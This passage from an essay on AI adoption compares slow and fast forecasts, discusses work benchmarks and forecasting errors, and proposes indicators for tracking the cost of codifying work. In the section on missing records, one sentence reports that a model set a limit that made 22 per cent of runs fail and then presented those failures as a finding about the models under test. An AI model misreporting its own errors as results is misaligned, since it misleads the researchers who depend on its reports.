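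The curve is probably too fast in assuming that firms act as soon as a project becomes profitable, since AT&T needed two to three years to prepare a single telephone exchange. It could be too slow in another respect, because a vendor that codifies a task once and sells the result to everyone would cut *C* for all firms at the same time.

*How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass's summary of MIT research, describes a calculation of this kind for computer vision, AI that interprets images. The researchers found that vision systems would be worth their cost only for work that accounts for less than 4 per cent of US labour pay, and concluded that the effect on jobs may be more gradual than exposure alone suggests. The cost barrier is probably lower for language models, because one general model serves many tasks, while a firm often has to train a vision system for its own.

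### Slow and fast forecasts

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat improving AI models, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate steps. They argue that the last step can go no faster than people and organisations change, as with earlier technologies. In slides about the argument, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and that for workers everything will change "yet mostly stay the same".

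In the adoption model, a spread of about thirty years corresponds to *C* falling by 5 per cent a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that regulation and the caution needed for safety slow adoption, and cheaper documentation would not shorten those delays.

The best-known fast forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI progresses during 2027 from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. How ordinary firms organise their work matters little to this scenario, because the decisive steps happen inside an AI company, where the work is software and tests give results within minutes. An insurer's lack of a written claims manual, for example, would not delay those steps. Both forecasts could therefore be roughly right for some years about different parts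 of the economy.

They differ more about what happens next. If AI becomes good enough to interview staff, write the rules and test them itself, *C* might fall by much more than 60 per cent a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an organisation still has to agree to the new way of working. The survey evidence on encouragement and workers' resistance to sharing their know-how give this some support.

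In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power slows. That delay of a year or two is small compared with the gap between their forecast and a timeline of "over decades".

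Nobody can yet check the slow forecast in the same way, because its main claim is about decades. But according to an online discussion titled *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would need almost no integration or codification before it became useful.

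### Which forecasts were too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own answers to a forecasting panel, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

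| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
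| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Forecasters' errors were largest for what AI can do and smaller for how much people use it at work, and their forecasts of GDP and total employment were right. We would expect this pattern if the adoption lag is real. The comparison is rough because a test score can triple in a year more easily than a share of all work can. Payroll evidence on young workers also suggests that narrower effects had already begun.

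Revenue is harder to reconcile with a slow forecast. Even AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would have $38 billion in annual revenue by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Much of this revenue probably comes from software development, since computing tasks made up nearly half of businesses' requests to Claude. If so, it shows fast adoption in the best-codified industry but is much weaker evidence about other industries. Revenue also includes chat subscriptions, which require no codification.

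Todd's explanation of his errors applies to adoption too. He had underestimated steady growth on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. In the second row of the adoption table, the share grows by about 43 per cent a year. Someone who saw it go from 20 to 29 per cent and added 9 points a year would expect 65 per cent in year 5, but the table shows that every firm has adopted by then.

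### Benchmarks with the paperwork already done

The Remote Labor Index appears to measure disruption directly because it uses real freelance jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared the AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. The best result rose to 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and to 41.3 per cent in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

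The rise is large, though better tools account for some of it. For the July tests, the Center gave agents a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result.

The result doesn't mean that firms can hand over 41 per cent of their remote work. Each project came with a written brief and the files it needed, both supplied by the professional who had done the job. Reviewers asked for anything missing and dropped work that required dealing with people or waiting to see results, keeping fewer than half of the original 550 projects. In the payback formula, every remaining project has *k* close to 1, so the index measures how much AI could save once somebody has prepared the work. The sample would have excluded account planning at the insurer.

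The index is a better guide to freelance markets, where clients have to write a brief anyway. Even there, cost and checking matter. The Center allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Claude Fable 5, the July leader. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the $633 that professionals charged on average. At a 41.3 per cent success rate and the same budget, each would cost about $360. Clients would also have to spot the failures. The Center's automated judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent.

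Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather some of the context themselves. The leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which appeared in November, and found that none met the standard.

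The 65 per cent can't be compared with the index's 41.3 per cent, because the first is the share of criteria met and the second is the share of whole projects accepted. Epoch's set of tasks is also biased towards failure, since the researchers removed a basic chart-making task once a model could do it reliably. Epoch now partly automates that task.

Missing records don't explain all the failures. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for one in Epoch's style, despite being given many examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A better manual might not have prevented such poor judgement. But the models did better on clearly defined tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a similar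 pattern in 2025 on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, where models did best when the brief, data and requirements were all specified.

### If capability rises evenly

Some forecasters expect AI to master one group of tasks after another, so that workers in each group go from safe to replaceable within a year or so. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on 6,648 text-based tasks from O\*NET. They used 41 language models, and people with experience of each job scored the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The fitted curve was roughly

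log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person).

The chance of success is 63 per cent on a one-hour task (log-odds of 0.54) and 57 per cent on a ten-hour task. On the mostly technical tasks that the evaluation organisation METR uses, the slope is −1.08 log-odds per tenfold increase in length, so going from one hour to ten would cut the chance from 63 to 37 per cent. With the flatter slope, better models improve short and long tasks by similar amounts. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on freelance projects did not fall as they got longer.

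Success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60 per cent in spring 2024 to over 70 per cent in summer 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text tasks will reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But the projection could just as easily be too low, because many forecasts from 2025 proved too slow.

The results by type of job are more useful for the codification question. Models succeeded on 63.9 per cent of office and administrative tasks, 56.0 per cent of management tasks and 55.6 per cent of computing tasks. Yet businesses send Claude 3.5 times as many computing requests as office requests. Capability on self-contained text tasks therefore can't explain why software leads, which makes repositories, tests and ease of checking more plausible explanations. The comparison is imperfect because the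 computing tasks were much longer on average (20 hours against 3), and because models had to answer in at most 700 words without opening any files, which hides most of what a coding agent does well.

If AI improves evenly across text tasks, codification matters more to the order in which they are automated. When AI handles invoices, claims and account plans about equally well, that order depends on the savings, how easily the output can be checked, legal constraints and how much preparation each task needs. The gap between text work and physical work, which the study excluded, still depends on the content of the tasks.

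Like the Remote Labor Index, the MIT test put all the necessary information in the prompt, and Mertens and colleagues warn that supplying it in practice may be difficult, costly or restricted by regulation. They argue that a gradual rise gives governments several years to prepare. This argument holds for capability, but adoption could still be sudden. In the bottom row of the adoption table, capability doesn't change, yet adoption rises from zero to two-thirds of firms in two years because all the firms start with poor documentation.

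### What could a forecaster track?

No official statistic measures how fast *C* falls, the quantity that matters most in the model. The price of AI is an imperfect substitute. Epoch's research found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, as Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief*. But the larger expense in documenting a process is often the time of people like Maria, who have to explain the exceptions, and their hours don't get cheaper as AI does.

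A forecaster could instead ask several suppliers each year what they would charge to automate the same standard process, such as matching 2,000 invoices a month at a firm with no written rules. The quotes would include the cost of integration as well as codification, which would help in forecasting payback. They would also depend on how willing suppliers were to lose money on early customers, so a fall in prices might not last.

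Management quality may be worth tracking too. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) found that British firms' management practices in 2020 predicted whether they used AI in 2023. The link with cloud computing was less than half as strong, and there was no link with robots or specialised software. The firms answered before ChatGPT existed, so the timing suits a forecast. But the technologies were at different stages in 2023, so the link with AI may weaken as AI becomes common, and good management covers far more than good records.

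Other indicators exist, or could exist, by industry or country:

| Indicator | Where it would be useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms with ERP and cloud software | Countries and industries, from official surveys | Doesn't show whether rules are written or records complete |
| Date when electronic invoicing became compulsory | Countries | Covers one kind of record, and governments may digitise other things at the same time |
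| Share of cases finished with no person involved | Insurance, banking, accounts departments | Includes work that older software already did, and firms define it differently |
| AI's pass rate on a sector's own tasks, retested yearly | Any sector with employers willing to take part | Small samples and subjective marking |
| How many people use AI almost daily | Countries | Measures first use, which needs little codification |
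| Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into clerical jobs | Industries, from payroll data | Moves late, and interest rates or earlier software can also change it |

The fourth follows a suggestion in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* that people regularly test AI on the tasks they actually do. To measure the effect of codification, an employer would have to run each task twice, once with a full brief and files and once with only what a new colleague would find. The gap between the two scores would show how much preparation helps, and repeating the test with newer models would show whether they need less of it. The gap would vary with how good the firm's files were to begin with, so describing a sector would require testing many firms.

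Low AI use in a country could mean that costs are falling slowly for its firms, or that its firms started with poor records and will adopt almost together. Census-style adoption rates look the same in both cases for several years. Suppliers' quotes would hardly fall if costs were the reason, but would fall quickly if poor records were, so a forecaster who can add only one new data series should probably collect those quotes.
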